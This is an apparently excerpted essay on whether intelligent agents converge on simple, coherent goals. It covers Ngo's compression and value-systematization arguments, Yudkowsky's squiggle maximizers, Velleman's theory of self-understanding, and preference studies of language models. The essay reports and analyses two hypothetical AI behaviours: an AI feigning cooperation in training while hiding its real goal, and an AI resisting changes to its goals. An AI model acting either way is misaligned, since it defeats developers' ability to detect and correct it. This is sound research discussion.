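A LessWrong participant claimed that highly capable agents will behave as if they had simple utility functions, then immediately asked what the argument for this was. The participant thought it couldn't be the usual coherence arguments, though someone might be able to rebuild those with assumptions about simplicity. An agent with a shuffled ranking of outcomes is safe from money pumps, but its goal still has no short description. According to *There are no coherence theorems*, some of the results people cite constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. These include Dutch book arguments and Cox's theorem, which derives the rules of probability from conditions on degrees of belief.

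Assuming simple goals can still help an observer predict an agent. Suppose a website lists flats from largest to smallest, and a flat-hunter takes the top one ten weeks in a row. An observer who expects simple policies will conclude that the flat-hunter takes whatever is listed first, while one who expects simple goals will conclude that it wants space. If the website changes the order, the two observers will predict different choices. The LessWrong participant thought that assuming simple policies was a good first guess for most agents, but that assuming simple goals predicts people better in unusual situations where they have time to think. Assuming simple goals may be a sensible way to guess what an agent wants, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to want something simple.

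In a large world, any coherent agent has a compact utility function in a weak sense. With a hundred features there would be more than 10⁴⁷ possible flats, and no machine could store a separate utility for each. If an agent can choose consistently between any two of them, something much smaller must generate its choices. A neural network with a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), at 16 bits each, takes up 16 billion bits. A description of its goal need not be much longer, and so would be tiny compared with the full list of utilities. But 16 billion bits can still encode a very intricate goal. The more interesting claim is that capable agents will end up with goals we could state in a sentence.

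### Ngo's argument from compression

In 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo set out an argument for this claim, without endorsing it. He was trying to put in his own terms the ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that an AI much smarter than people would probably destroy them. Yudkowsky's best-known illustration is an AI that makes as many paperclips as it can. He says he meant an AI that developed its own goal in training, to make tiny molecules shaped like paperclips, which he now calls "squiggles". People often use the example to describe an AI given a badly chosen instruction instead.

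Ngo's argument has three steps:

1. As agents become more intelligent, they represent things in a more compressed form.
2. The simplest goals resemble filling the universe with squiggles.
3. As AIs become more intelligent, their goals will therefore converge on something of this kind.

Ngo supports the claim about compression by defining intelligence as the ability to discover patterns in the world and take advantage of them. Someone who recognizes a cat in a grid of pixels can remember "cat" and a few details instead of every pixel. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who created a prize for compressing text, is the best-known advocate of the view that intelligence is about compression. Ngo thinks the success of networks that learn by predicting their own training data has vindicated Hutter.

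If this is right, capable agents will have compressed beliefs, but it doesn't follow that their goals will be simple or their preferences coherent. The feature-counting rule takes only 3 bits to describe and still produces cyclic preferences. Compression might improve self-predictability if the agent could summarize its past choices in a rule and apply that rule quickly.

The claim about the simplest goals relies on two properties. One is that they are *decomposable*, meaning the agent can evaluate an outcome by scoring its parts separately and adding the scores, as with size, quiet and light. With ten features of three levels each, a decomposable utility function needs at most 30 numbers, one for each level of each feature, while an arbitrary one needs 59,049. Counting squiggles is also decomposable, because each squiggle adds the same amount wherever the others are.

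The other property is a broad scope. An agent with the goal "make as many squiggles as possible in this room" would need to know exactly what counts as the room, such as whether it includes the doorway or the space inside the walls. Ngo suggests that "in our lightcone", roughly the part of the universe that we could ever affect, is easier to define precisely. He first proposed goals with no limit at all, but revised this after another researcher, Scott Garrabrant, pointed out that unbounded utility functions violate some conditions of rationality.

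Ngo calls arguments about which goals are simplest vague and speculative, and this one has gaps. A decomposable goal can have a very long description. If each squiggle has to carry 27 marks in the order of our shuffled cards, describing the squiggle takes about 93 bits, and a more elaborate squiggle could take millions. Also, the simplest utility function gives every outcome the same number, so an agent under pressure only to simplify its goal would end up wanting nothing. Something else has to stop the process before then, and whether it stops at squiggles depends on what that is.

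Even if Ngo is right about which goals are simplest, that doesn't show that any agent will have one. An agent with a decomposable goal would be coherent if it always chose the action with the highest expected total, because the goal assigns a number to every outcome. But it might find its own actions hard to predict, since the goal's broad scope gives it an enormous planning problem. For example, it could be confident that there will be many squiggles without knowing what it will be doing in a few months.

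### How many values become one

For goals to converge, agents need some way to replace their goals with simpler ones. Ngo describes one in *Value systematization*. He uses the term for what happens when an agent comes to see the values it already has as instances of simpler and broader ones. Physicists did something similar with their beliefs when they began to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

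His clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else, such as that honesty, dignity and kindness matter. They come to care mainly about maximizing welfare, and treat their other values as approximations to that goal or ways of achieving it. They may behave as before in everyday life but choose very differently in unfamiliar cases, such as a philosopher's thought experiment.

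Utilitarians disagree about what welfare is, and Ngo sees their answers as different compromises between simplicity and keeping their original values. An objective-list utilitarian keeps a list of things that make a life go well. A preference utilitarian replaces the list with whatever people prefer, and so has to count preferences that seem pointless. A hedonic utilitarian cares only about pleasure. Some hedonic utilitarians would like to fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, whether or not it formed human minds. If the best arrangement turned out to be a small brain circuit, they would in effect want to maximize a squiggle.

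Ngo also says that sympathy for hedonic utilitarianism is strongly correlated with intelligence, which he finds somewhat worrying. Even if the correlation is real, it is weak evidence that capable agents converge on compact utility functions, because intelligent people may be more likely to study moral philosophy, where a theory gains credit for being simple.

Ngo calls an agent's attachment to its existing values *conservatism*. The flats illustrate what a conservative agent may give up for simplicity. The agent with the shuffled ranking could shorten its goal from about 93 bits to 5.6 by switching to one of the 48 rankings that go feature by feature. But even the closest of the 48 would usually reverse more than a hundred of the agent's 351 preferences. In each of those pairs, it would then choose the flat it now considers worse, so it would have to care a great deal about brevity to make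 the change.

People differ in how much they systematize their values, and the same person may do it in one area but not another. Ngo observes that we feel a strong urge to systematize our morality but rarely our taste in food. He thinks AIs may systematize their values much less than humans do.

It is also unclear which simpler value an agent would adopt. In Ngo's examples, an AI that values obedience and human morality might come to want whatever people would have wanted in some idealized setting, while one that values curiosity and access to tools might come to want power over the world. Values can also become narrower, which he calls *concretization*. An AI that wants resources may end up wanting only money if its training continues in environments where money is the only resource.

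Systematization makes goals simpler and can make them more coherent by giving the agent one standard for settling conflicts. Its effect on self-predictability is mixed. Someone with a strict rule against lying knows in advance that they won't lie, while a utilitarian may have to work out the consequences first. Ngo replies that utilitarians usually avoid this work by adopting helpful goals and pursuing them in most cases without recalculating. He adds that a long list of separate rules can also be slow to apply, as when religious scholars debate at length how a scriptural rule applies to modern life.

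### Storing what one could work out

In a second post, Ngo raised objections to his own argument. One is that compressed knowledge can be slow to use. In principle, all of chemistry follows from the Standard Model, the basic theory of particle physics, but deriving the answers to a chemistry exam from it would take far too long. People and language models therefore store huge numbers of facts that they could in theory derive. Ngo expects that even a superintelligence would save time by keeping many other representations alongside its compressed ones.

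Ngo therefore replaces compression with *systematicity*, the extent to which an agent's representations form a hierarchy in which it could rederive those at the bottom from simple ones at the top. He imagines a park ranger who knows a vast number of facts about the park's animals and then learns about evolution. The ranger keeps the facts, but ideas such as kin altruism, or helping one's relatives, now connect them, and the ranger can better predict how an unfamiliar animal will behave. Ngo also compares a mind with simple representations to a company with few employees, and a mind with systematic ones to a company with few competing power blocs. He admits he can't rigorously justify the claim that intelligence makes minds more systematic.

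This repair works better than it may seem, because the memory a goal takes up is different from the length of its shortest description. The agent that ranks flats by size, then quiet, then light could store all 351 answers in a table and look them up instead of applying its rule. The table would fill 351 bits of memory, but specifying the ranking would still take only 5.6 bits, since the rule generates the whole table. The table may even help the agent forecast its choices more quickly. The need for speed is therefore a reason to expect agents to use a lot of memory, but it doesn't rule out simple goals.

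The repair fails if the agent can't derive the lower levels from the top. The ranger can't work out from evolutionary theory which animals live in the park. Similarly, an agent might have one value at the top and many attachments below that don't follow from it, and a full statement of its goals would have to include them all.

### Whether goals shrink along with beliefs

Another objection is that the pressure to compress beliefs may not apply to goals. An agent with bad beliefs makes bad predictions, so it has a reason to improve its beliefs, but a strange or complicated goal doesn't make its predictions any worse.

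Ngo replies that the line between goals and beliefs is blurred. Wanting money to rent a flat is much like believing that money would help you get it. He suggests that even wanting something for its own sake is roughly like believing that it would be good, with "good" left vague. The comparison is convincing for money, because an agent can discover that money doesn't help, but less so for things the agent wants for their own sake, because nothing it observes has to count against wanting them.

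He also argues that agents benefit from systematizing their goals. An agent with many conflicting goals and no easy way to resolve the conflicts will struggle to act coherently. It will also run into cases that its concepts don't cover, especially if it pursues its goals hard enough to seek out unusual options. If it settles each case arbitrarily, its concepts will become more and more complicated. The alternative is to systematize its goals by looking for principles that cover all these cases.

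Conflicts between goals give an agent a reason to become coherent, but it can resolve them in a simple or a complicated way. One reader asked why it shouldn't just follow whichever value feels stronger at the time, as people often do. Unfamiliar cases are a better reason to expect simplicity, because no agent can store a decision in advance for every case it might meet. It needs a way to decide cases as they come up. That could be a short principle, but it could also be a large neural network, which will give an answer for any case we show it and may not follow any rule we could summarize.

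### Even numbers and the edge of the earth

A commenter called sunwillrise objected that Ngo was using "simpler" in two senses. An AI might have to pick a number from 1 to 10, with the goal of picking 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. There are 1,024 possible sets of numbers from 1 to 10, so specifying an arbitrary one takes 10 bits. The AI then becomes more intelligent and learns the concept of an even number. If this is one of 32 such concepts it has, it can specify its goal in 5 bits. But it still picks from the same five numbers, so in another sense its goal hasn't changed.

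The same thing happens to a flat-hunter that knows the flats only by serial number and then learns about size, quiet and light. If it always preferred larger flats, it can now describe that preference in a few words instead of listing the flats, but all 351 of its answers stay the same. A better ontology shortens the description of a goal without changing the goal. According to sunwillrise, Ngo's argument therefore gives no reason to expect agents to end up with goals that would look simple to us.

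Ngo replied that goals don't always survive a change of ontology. Suppose someone who believes that the earth is flat wants to reach its edge, and then learns that it is round. To keep the old goal, they would need a very long description of an imaginary world in which the photographs from space are fake and the laws of physics are wrong. They would more naturally adopt a goal that is simple in their new ontology, such as going into space or reaching the poles.

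Ngo thinks this also applies, less strongly, to concepts that merely turn out to be messy. Suppose someone with a goal about "air" learns that air is about 78 percent nitrogen, 21 percent oxygen and 0.93 percent argon, and wonders whether a mixture with slightly different proportions counts. They could decide each such case separately, or replace "air" with the simpler concept of a gas. Many old goals might come to be defined by the same few simple concepts in this way.

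In response, sunwillrise accepted that different goals in the old ontology can become the same goal in the new one, and that the new ontology allows goals the agent couldn't have had before. But they expected an agent's new goal, translated back into its old concepts, to differ only slightly from its original goal.

The two examples are compatible. An agent that learns the word "even" can still identify the five numbers as easily as before, but a traveller who learns that the earth is round has no edge to reach. How much an agent's goals change therefore depends on how many of its concepts break down as it learns. When concepts do break down, the agent's old preferences don't settle what it should want next, and simplicity can determine the outcome. But even the traveller ends up wanting to go into space, which is recognizably related to the old goal and nothing like a squiggle.

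### More concepts and more goals

A more intelligent agent can also think about more things. Another commenter pointed out that the mathematician Terence Tao probably has a more compressed representation of calculus than most of us, but he can also represent a great deal of mathematics that most of us can't, so his representation of mathematics as a whole may well be more complex. The same could be true of goals. A dog seems to have more complex goals than a paramecium, and a human more complex goals than a dog. Tao presumably wants to prove theorems whose statements few people understand.

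This comparison isn't a controlled test, since dogs and people differ in much besides intelligence. But it casts doubt on the inference that an agent that compresses each of its goals will have simple goals overall. If an agent halves the length of each goal but ends up with three times as many goals, a full description of what it wants becomes 50% longer.

It may not be possible to separate an agent's goals from the rest of its mind. tsvibt (2025), in *Ah Motiva 2*, argues that a single human value isn't one concept, one plan or one piece of the brain. Someone who meets a friend after many years may feel a rush of warmth that soon fades, because the habits that once made up the friendship have gone. tsvibt leaves open the possibility that a more cleanly designed mind might keep its values apart from everything else. If a mind didn't keep them apart, we would have to describe much of it to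 state its goals.

### Where convergence might stop

Even if capable agents come under pressure to simplify their goals, something could stop them before they reach the simplest ones. The most obvious obstacle is training, since an AI that makes squiggles instead of doing its job will get less reward. Ngo replies that an AI that understands its situation might do its job only to gain people's trust, while waiting for a chance to pursue its real goal. Its behaviour in training would then depend very little on that goal, so training could keep simplifying the goal without anyone seeing a difference.

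Developers could use other tools to prevent this, such as examining a network's internal workings or testing it on inputs designed to bring out bad behaviour. Ngo thinks they may well succeed, but he regards this as just another way of saying that AI alignment will turn out to be solvable. Developers also have commercial reasons to prefer goals with a narrow scope. A company that wants good computer code loses little if its AI cares only about the code.

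The objection Ngo finds most compelling is that the AI itself would resist changes to its goals. Such changes would usually make it worse at achieving its current ones, so it would make some sacrifices to keep them, even losing some intelligence. This obstacle doesn't get weaker as the AI becomes more capable, unlike the obstacles that people put in its way. Ngo suggests that theories of ideal agents should perhaps treat conserving existing goals as just as important as simplicity. He stresses that this objection counts mainly against squiggles. An AI could be just as determined to keep a different goal that people would dislike.

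In *Value systematization*, he had already given two reasons for doubting that AIs would end up with squiggles. Artificial networks have fewer limits on size and data than human brains, so they may have less need to simplify. And a superintelligence would still think in concepts at many levels, as we do, so "maximize power" or even "maximize human flourishing" might be nearly as easy for it to express as a goal about molecules, and much closer to what it wanted before.

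Evolution is perhaps the best evidence that strong optimization need not produce a simple goal. It selected our ancestors only for leaving descendants, yet it produced creatures that want food, friends, status, music and many other things for their own sake. Those who expect convergence answer that people can't rewrite their own minds, while an AI might be able to. That ability would remove one obstacle to convergence, but the AI could still choose to keep its goals as they are.

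If goals did converge on the simplest decomposable ones, agents would gain simplicity and probably coherence, but not necessarily self-predictability. A squiggle maximizer's choices would be at least as hard to work out in advance as those of a chess player that wants only to win.

### How much depends on the squiggles

Yudkowsky joined the discussion to say that his case depends on an AI making things that would have no value, even from a very broad-minded point of view. Those things need not be small, simple squiggles, and the AI might prefer to build giant mechanical clocks.

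He expects small things because many different goals give one point for each item of some kind, and an agent can make more items if each is as small as the goal allows. People similarly choose to buy a cookie for a dollar instead of a hundred thousand dollars. This prediction about what would fill the universe doesn't require a goal with a short description, since the smallest acceptable item could still have a very complicated design.

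When Ngo asked how likely squiggles were, Yudkowsky said he had never considered the question. He guessed that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles, but thought this figure could be off by a factor of ten or even a hundred. He also said it wouldn't shock him if their goals were far more complicated than human ones. Training might produce preferences much faster than evolution and human learning do, and an AI might keep many of them after reflection, though he thought its keeping them was much less likely. Alternatively, random details in the way it first reflected on its goals might become permanent.

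*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* also considers AIs driven by a complex mix of strange motives. It argues that such AIs might still behave well in new situations, much as image classifiers can be reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes no person would. But it says that relying on such AIs to turn down power would be extremely dangerous once they are smarter than us. Worrying about what capable AIs will want therefore doesn't require expecting their goals to be simple.

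### What training simplifies

Neural networks have a bias towards simplicity. When trained on dots that lie roughly on a line, they tend to learn something like a straight line instead of a wild curve that touches every dot. In a phenomenon called *grokking*, a network seems to have stopped improving on its training examples, then, after much more training, becomes far better at examples it has never seen. The usual explanation is that it has replaced memorized answers with a simpler rule. Ngo summarizes value systematization as "grokking values".

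But this evidence concerns the function from inputs to outputs that a network learns. For an agent, that function is its policy, and a simple policy needn't come from a simple goal, as with the flat-hunter that always takes the first flat on the list. Developers often strengthen the bias with *regularization*, such as a penalty on large parameters, but this too applies to the whole network, not specifically to its goal.

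The goal may also be too small a part of the network for the bias to have much effect on it. Replacing the shuffled ranking with the ranking by size, then quiet, then light would save about 87 bits. In a network of 16 billion bits, that is less than one part in 180 million. With ten features it would save about 850,000 bits, or about one part in 19,000. And if a simpler goal required more elaborate plans, as utilitarianism might, the network as a whole could become more complicated. Ngo acknowledges this problem and thinks solving it will take a more sophisticated notion of simplicity.

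The bias is most likely to affect an agent's goals when its training doesn't fully determine them. Suppose the largest flat on every training list is also the quietest, and the network learns to choose it. Its goal may be space, quiet, or some mixture of the two, and it will probably keep choosing by whichever is simplest for it to represent. But "quietest" might be simpler for a network that already had a good detector for noise, while "largest" was simpler for another, and there would be no reason for either network to prefer squiggles.

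Ngo mentions one kind of training that would act more directly on an agent's intentions. If developers rewarded AIs for accurately describing what they were about to do, the AIs might learn to favour intentions they could describe and justify quickly. Their intentions would then become simpler even without a general pressure to compress.

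## What an agent that aims to understand itself would favour

If developers rewarded an AI for describing its intentions accurately, it would have a reason to keep them easy to describe. Velleman thinks people have a similar reason even without outside rewards, because we all have a drive to understand ourselves. On his theory, our behaviour counts as action when this drive helps to guide it.

His main example is the person who starts out sobbing and ends up having "a good cry". At first, grief alone produces the tears, and the person may not even notice that they are crying. Once they see what they are crying about, both the grief and their understanding of it keep the tears coming. If they couldn't think of anything to cry about, they would wonder what was going on, and the tears would taper off.

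Velleman compares this person to an actor who improvises while really feeling the character's emotions. The actor has to stay in character or the scene won't make sense. In ordinary life we are both the actor and the audience, and the character we play is ourselves.

Velleman (1996), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, argues that reasoning about what to do must have an aim we can state without using words like "rational". Telling someone to do whatever is rational is like sending a hunter out after "the quarry" without saying which animal that is. He proposes that the aim is self-understanding. He claims that a drive to understand ourselves would explain a lot about how people act, but he doesn't claim to have proved that we have one.

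### Knowing what and knowing why

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy complained that Velleman switches between two aims, knowing what one is doing and knowing why. Velleman (2004), in *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, answers that an agent wants a description of its action that also explains it. He imagines Dancy shopping for shoes. "Buying shoes I don't need" accurately describes what Dancy is doing but doesn't explain why. A better description would connect the purchase with his motives and circumstances. An action is *intelligible* to an agent if it makes sense in light of the agent's motives and circumstances.

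On this theory, a reason for doing something is a fact that would help the agent explain doing it, and a reason against is a fact that would make it harder to explain. For example, Dancy already has enough shoes, which is a reason against buying more.

An agent can be self-predictable without knowing why it acts. The agent with the coin-toss table correctly predicts every choice it makes, but it doesn't know why it prefers one flat to another. It knows what it is doing only in the way that Dancy knows he is buying shoes he doesn't need.

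### Intentions that make themselves true

According to Velleman, an agent makes sure it knows what it is doing by not acting until it knows what it is going to do. It can know this in advance because its expectation helps to cause the action. On this view, an intention is an expectation that makes itself true. Suppose the flat-hunter thinks, "I'm going to take the quiet flat." It is inclined to do what it expects to do, so the thought makes it more likely to take that flat, and when it does, it already knows what it is doing.

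The agent that defies every forecast it reads could never have an intention of this kind, because expecting to take one flat would make it take the other. Most of us can have such intentions. Since the expectation settles the choice, an agent can form that expectation without first deciding whether people may assign probabilities to their options while deliberating.

Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, extends the idea from single actions to character. Thinking of yourself as shy, or as interested in jazz, can help make you so. Velleman supports the claim that people bring themselves into line with their self-descriptions by citing experiments in which people came to want things that researchers had induced them to choose, or showed emotions that researchers had led them to think they had. He calls this perhaps the most robust finding in social psychology, though many famous results in the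 field have failed to replicate. Even if he is right, adjusting our wants to match our choices doesn't make them simpler, since someone who takes a dark flat under pressure and then comes to like the dark has one more want than before.

An agent can make its forecasts come true by following through on its intentions, however long its goal takes to describe. The agent with the shuffled ranking can intend to take 2-1-3 and then take it as reliably as the agent that ranks by size.

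The forecast doesn't have to come early, either. An agent that chooses between puzzles can spend Monday solving them, form an intention to take the better flat, and take it a moment later. It then knows what it is doing and why, although its Sunday forecasts are right only half the time. It could get all hundred forecasts right by resolving every Sunday to choose the first puzzle and sticking to that. But it would then end up in the worse flat about half the time, and it would be less intelligible despite being more predictable, because it would have trouble explaining why it hadn't used its two hours to find out which flat was better when it wanted the better one.

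Self-fulfilling thoughts sometimes fail. Velleman explains weakness of will by saying that people get used to believing things about themselves before they are true, and don't notice when those beliefs stop coming true. O'Donoghue and Rabin's impatient person, for example, puts off a report every Saturday and sincerely expects to write it the next. A thought like "I'll do it next week" usually makes itself true, so it feels like knowledge even when it is wrong. An agent that relies on such thoughts may know itself well most of the time but be badly overconfident when they fail.

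### Why consistent preferences are easier to understand

Velleman's 1993 essay "The Story of Rational Action" applies his theory to the foundations of decision theory. He later summarized it as arguing that decision theory's axioms are norms of rationality because preferences that satisfy them can always be characterized "in integrative terms". Such a characterization gives the agent the same kind of self-knowledge that reasons usually provide.

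Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem suggests how coherence could help an agent understand itself. The description "it maximizes expected utility" fits every choice of an agent that satisfies the theorem's axioms, but not the choices of an agent with circular preferences. An agent that wants to understand itself therefore has a reason to be consistent, even if it never meets the dealer in money-pump arguments who exploits circular preferences to take its money.

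An agent can also understand its choices without a utility function. The feature-counting agent can explain each choice by saying that it takes whichever flat wins on more features. But if it pays three units to go from A to C to B and back to A, it can't say what it was trying to achieve by making all three moves. So the drive gives this agent a reason to change if it thinks about the trip as a whole, but much less of one if it considers its choices one at a time.

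The theorem also guarantees only that a utility function exists, not that the agent can learn much about itself from it. "I maximize expected utility" is true of every coherent agent, including the one with the shuffled ranking. To find out why it took 1-3-2 instead of 3-1-1, that agent has to look at its table, where it will learn only that 1-3-2 has the higher number. The agent that goes by size, then quiet, then light can say that it wanted more space. It seems to understand itself better, and if so, an agent that wants to understand itself has some reason to prefer a simple goal to a merely coherent one.

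### Short explanations and short goals

Velleman's account of identity crises seems to support this argument. On this account, we each have a self-image that shows how our characteristics fit together into one personality. If it contradicts itself or conflicts with our experience, it can start to disintegrate, and we may feel that we no longer know who we are. Someone with hundreds of unrelated wants might seem likely to have such a crisis.

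But Velleman's agent has to explain its present action, and that explanation can be short even if a full description of its goals would be long. In Velleman's everyday examples, someone whistles because they are happy, turns down wine because they don't drink, arrives early because they are punctual, and keeps a woman's picture on the wall because they admire her. He uses these examples to argue that many good reasons have nothing to do with finding means to an end. The explanations are also very short, and none of them depends on how many other things the person cares about, so someone with five hundred attachments can explain each action by mentioning one of them.

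A short goal can still leave an action hard to explain. A chess player's goal of winning accounts equally well for every move the player makes, but explaining why the player moved the knight instead of the bishop may take pages of analysis.

An agent can have a consistent self-image without having consistent wants. A man may want to live near his family and also want to get as far away from them as possible. "I'm torn about my family" is a consistent description of him, and it explains why he keeps looking at flats in two cities. A self-image that is too simple may also fail to give him a sense of who he is. Velleman says that this sense relies on qualities that distinguish us from other people, and a very short description fits many people.

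The best case for simplicity comes from Velleman's account of norms. When we consciously adopt a norm, it guides our behaviour and also gives us a generalization that helps us understand it. A person who decides to be a non-drinker no longer has to explain each refused glass separately. They also have a new incentive to refuse the next one, because accepting it would make their behaviour harder to understand. The drive to understand ourselves could therefore lead us to replace many separate decisions with a few rules.

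Such rules make an agent's policy easier to describe, but they don't necessarily give it a compact utility function. Each norm covers only what he calls "some region of our conduct", such as drinking or punctuality, so someone who adopts many of them has a long list. Value systematization would go further and treat these norms as special cases of one broader value. The rules needn't be coherent either, since "take whichever flat wins on more features" could be one of them.

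In *How We Get Along* (2009), Velleman argues that people make sense of themselves more simply, and so more reliably, when they cooperate honestly with others, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. They do this through "scenarios" that everyone in their society recognizes. A restaurant customer, for example, knows what to do next and could explain it to anyone, because everyone knows how restaurants work. But shared customs, such as those for weddings, can be extremely complicated. An agent that relied on them would probably come to want much the same things as its neighbours, and those needn't be few or simple.

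### Changing the picture instead of the person

In *Practical Reflection*, Velleman (1989) uses looking at your face in a mirror as a model for how we reason about what to do. We come to understand our conduct partly by making it easier to understand. We can also improve our self-model without changing our conduct. The flat-hunter that thinks it weighs all three features equally, but always takes the sunniest flat, could start giving them equal weight. It could also admit that it only cares about light, and would then understand itself perfectly well while choosing as before.

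An agent can also make sense of incoherent preferences by learning to expect them, as the impatient person learned to expect their own delays. People can even make sense of a complete reversal by telling a story about it. A reformed gambler's preferences at fifty contradict the ones they had at twenty, but the story of how they lost everything and gave up betting makes both understandable.

An agent could also arrange its life so that there is very little to explain, by eating the same breakfast every day, taking the same walk and never moving house. Theories that minds work to minimize surprise face a similar difficulty, the dark-room objection. A dark, quiet room holds very few surprises, yet people and animals don't shut themselves away in one. The usual reply treats a living creature's needs as expectations: the creature expects to be warm, fed and active, so it would soon find the dark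 room very surprising.

Velleman can answer the objection without turning wants into expectations. He describes the drive towards self-understanding as a second-order motive, one that concerns how we act on our other motives and can only reinforce or oppose them. A sensible believer doesn't try to collect as many truths as possible, which would mean memorizing the phone book. Similarly, he says, a rational agent doesn't try to do as many intelligible things as it can. It does things only if they make sense and it has some other motive for doing them.

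Someone who likes company and daylight has no such motive for sitting in a dark room, and would find it very hard to explain why they were there. They couldn't explain it by saying that sitting there is easy to understand. According to Velleman, a reason influences an agent by explaining the action, and the action can't be explained by appealing only to that influence. The reason therefore has to include something else that moves the agent.

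This answers the extreme case well, but a milder version of the problem remains. If the drive can reinforce one motive and oppose another, it can tip a close decision. Suppose the flat-hunter is almost equally drawn to a flat like its present one and to a converted lighthouse. It could easily explain taking the ordinary flat, so the drive would push it that way. After many such decisions, it might have a duller life than its other motives would have given it. The size of this effect would depend on the strength of the drive, and an agent that cared enormously about understanding itself might turn down anything it couldn't immediately explain.

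### Vices and acts out of character

Clea Rees, a philosopher at Cardiff University, discusses Velleman's argument that a lazy person with ambitions would make more sense to themselves if they overcame their laziness, which conflicts with the ambitions. This is close to the claim that the drive favours fewer and more consistent motives. But as Rees points out, Velleman assumes that the person can't give up the ambitions instead, or would make less sense to themselves if they did. Someone who settles happily for an undemanding job has also got rid of the conflict. A wish to be free of conflict doesn't determine which motive the person should keep, just as coherence didn't determine which of 13 rankings the flat-hunter should adopt.

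Rees also argues that keeping some vices can make more sense to an agent than reforming. A man who has been a miser for forty years would be baffled by himself if he suddenly gave away his fortune, and he might become easier to understand by growing even stingier. For Rees, such cases count against Velleman's claim that facts about intelligibility can ground norms for how we should act. They also count against the idea that the drive to understand oneself would simplify an agent's goals. A person with tangled but familiar motives may find it easier to understand themselves as they are than to explain why they suddenly want only one thing.

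Rees also objects that people can deliberately do things that fit neither their own idea of themselves nor anyone else's. A timid, law-abiding clerk might steal a bicycle, knowing that it was completely unlike him. If that is a genuine action, then not every action aims at making sense. Velleman's defenders could look for a hidden motive, such as boredom with being so law-abiding, and the clerk may well have one. But if they can always rescue the theory by finding a motive, then almost anything an agent does will count as intelligible, and the drive will constrain its goals very little.

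Velleman reports that Phil Clark doubts there is a single aim behind all our actions. Someone looking for their keys wants to find their keys, and needn't have a general aim of finding whatever they look for. Similarly, Clark suggests, someone making shrimp Alfredo may want their shrimp-related behaviour to make sense without having a general aim of making sense.

Velleman replies that we need the general aim to choose. Before you decide whether to cook or go out, you are trying to do whichever makes more sense, so you can't yet be trying to make sense of your cooking in particular. This seems right about options we compare with each other, but most comparisons are local. You can choose between cooking and going out without reconciling your dinner with your career or friendships. An agent could make sense of each choice as it came up and never have a reason to fit all its goals together.

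### Whether the aim supports itself

The philosopher David Enoch has asked why anyone should care about the aim of self-understanding, even if all agents have it. Perhaps we could be "shmagents", who are just like agents but lack this aim. Velleman had already argued that nobody can ask this question without having the aim. If you wonder whether to go on being an agent, you are thinking about what to do, and so you are already trying to make sense of it. You can stop being an agent by falling asleep, but you are still one while you reason about whether to stop.

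He adds that the process of making sense of ourselves "affirms itself". We already tend to do what makes sense to us. If we notice this and adopt it as a norm, we become easier to understand, because we have a general description of how we make decisions. Aiming to understand ourselves therefore leads us to approve of that aim.

But the aim of understanding herself could also lead an agent to reject that aim. A committed utilitarian, for example, thinks of herself as caring only about welfare. Given that self-image, it makes sense for her to treat only facts about welfare as reasons, and to ignore how easily she could explain an action. If she deliberates just as Velleman describes, she will conclude that an action's making sense is no reason to do it. The drive to understand herself may still influence her, but she will regard it much as a reluctant addict regards a craving. Her goal is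 about as simple and unified as a human goal can be, and it turns her against the aim of understanding herself. Someone with many loyalties and habits, and no theory about which of them matter, might be quite happy with that aim.

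## What measurements of language models show

Language models are the easiest real agents to test for coherence, simplicity and self-predictability, because researchers can ask them the same question thousands of times in slightly different forms. Most tests so far concern coherence, fewer concern self-prediction, and very few concern simplicity.

### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

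Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested coherence in 23 models. They assembled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and had each model choose between two at a time, answering only "A" or "B". They asked about only some of the 124,750 possible pairs, and presented each of those in both orders in case the order affected the answer.

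Researchers sampled sets of three outcomes and checked whether a model's preferences formed a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing at random between each pair would produce a circle in a quarter of the sets. The largest models produced one in fewer than 1 percent, and smaller models did so more often.

They also fitted a utility function that allows for some randomness. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

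P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at zero. If two outcomes have the same average utility, the choice is a coin toss. If the gap between their averages equals the square root in the formula, the model picks the better one 84 percent of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models'. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. On questions without fixed options, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

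These tests measure coherence at a single moment. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to choose between $1,000 now and another sum in 1 to 60 months. An agent that discounts exponentially reduces a payment's value by the same percentage for each month of delay, while one that discounts hyperbolically reduces it by a larger percentage for the first months than for later ones. The hyperbolic curve fitted larger models' choices better. An agent that kept discounting this way from month to month could reverse its preferences as a payment approached, much as O'Donoghue and Rabin's impatient person does.

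### Preferences that don't change the work

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first repeated the fitting procedure with four kinds of outcome: policies, and lives saved among people of various religions, people of various countries, and animals of various species. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4 percent of the choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9 percent for every model and kind of outcome.

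They then told each model that it was competing to write the best essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation from Chinese, and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged which of the two entries was better, without knowing which outcome went with which entry.

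Excluding ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. But the models could do better work, and the judges could recognize it. When Zhou and Ackerman simply told the models to try hard, the resulting entry won 76.8 percent of the time, with a reliable advantage in 25 of the 28 combinations.

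The models may have given little weight to a promise from an imaginary sponsor, but they didn't ignore such promises altogether. When the sponsor offered to fund something harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries written with no sponsor.

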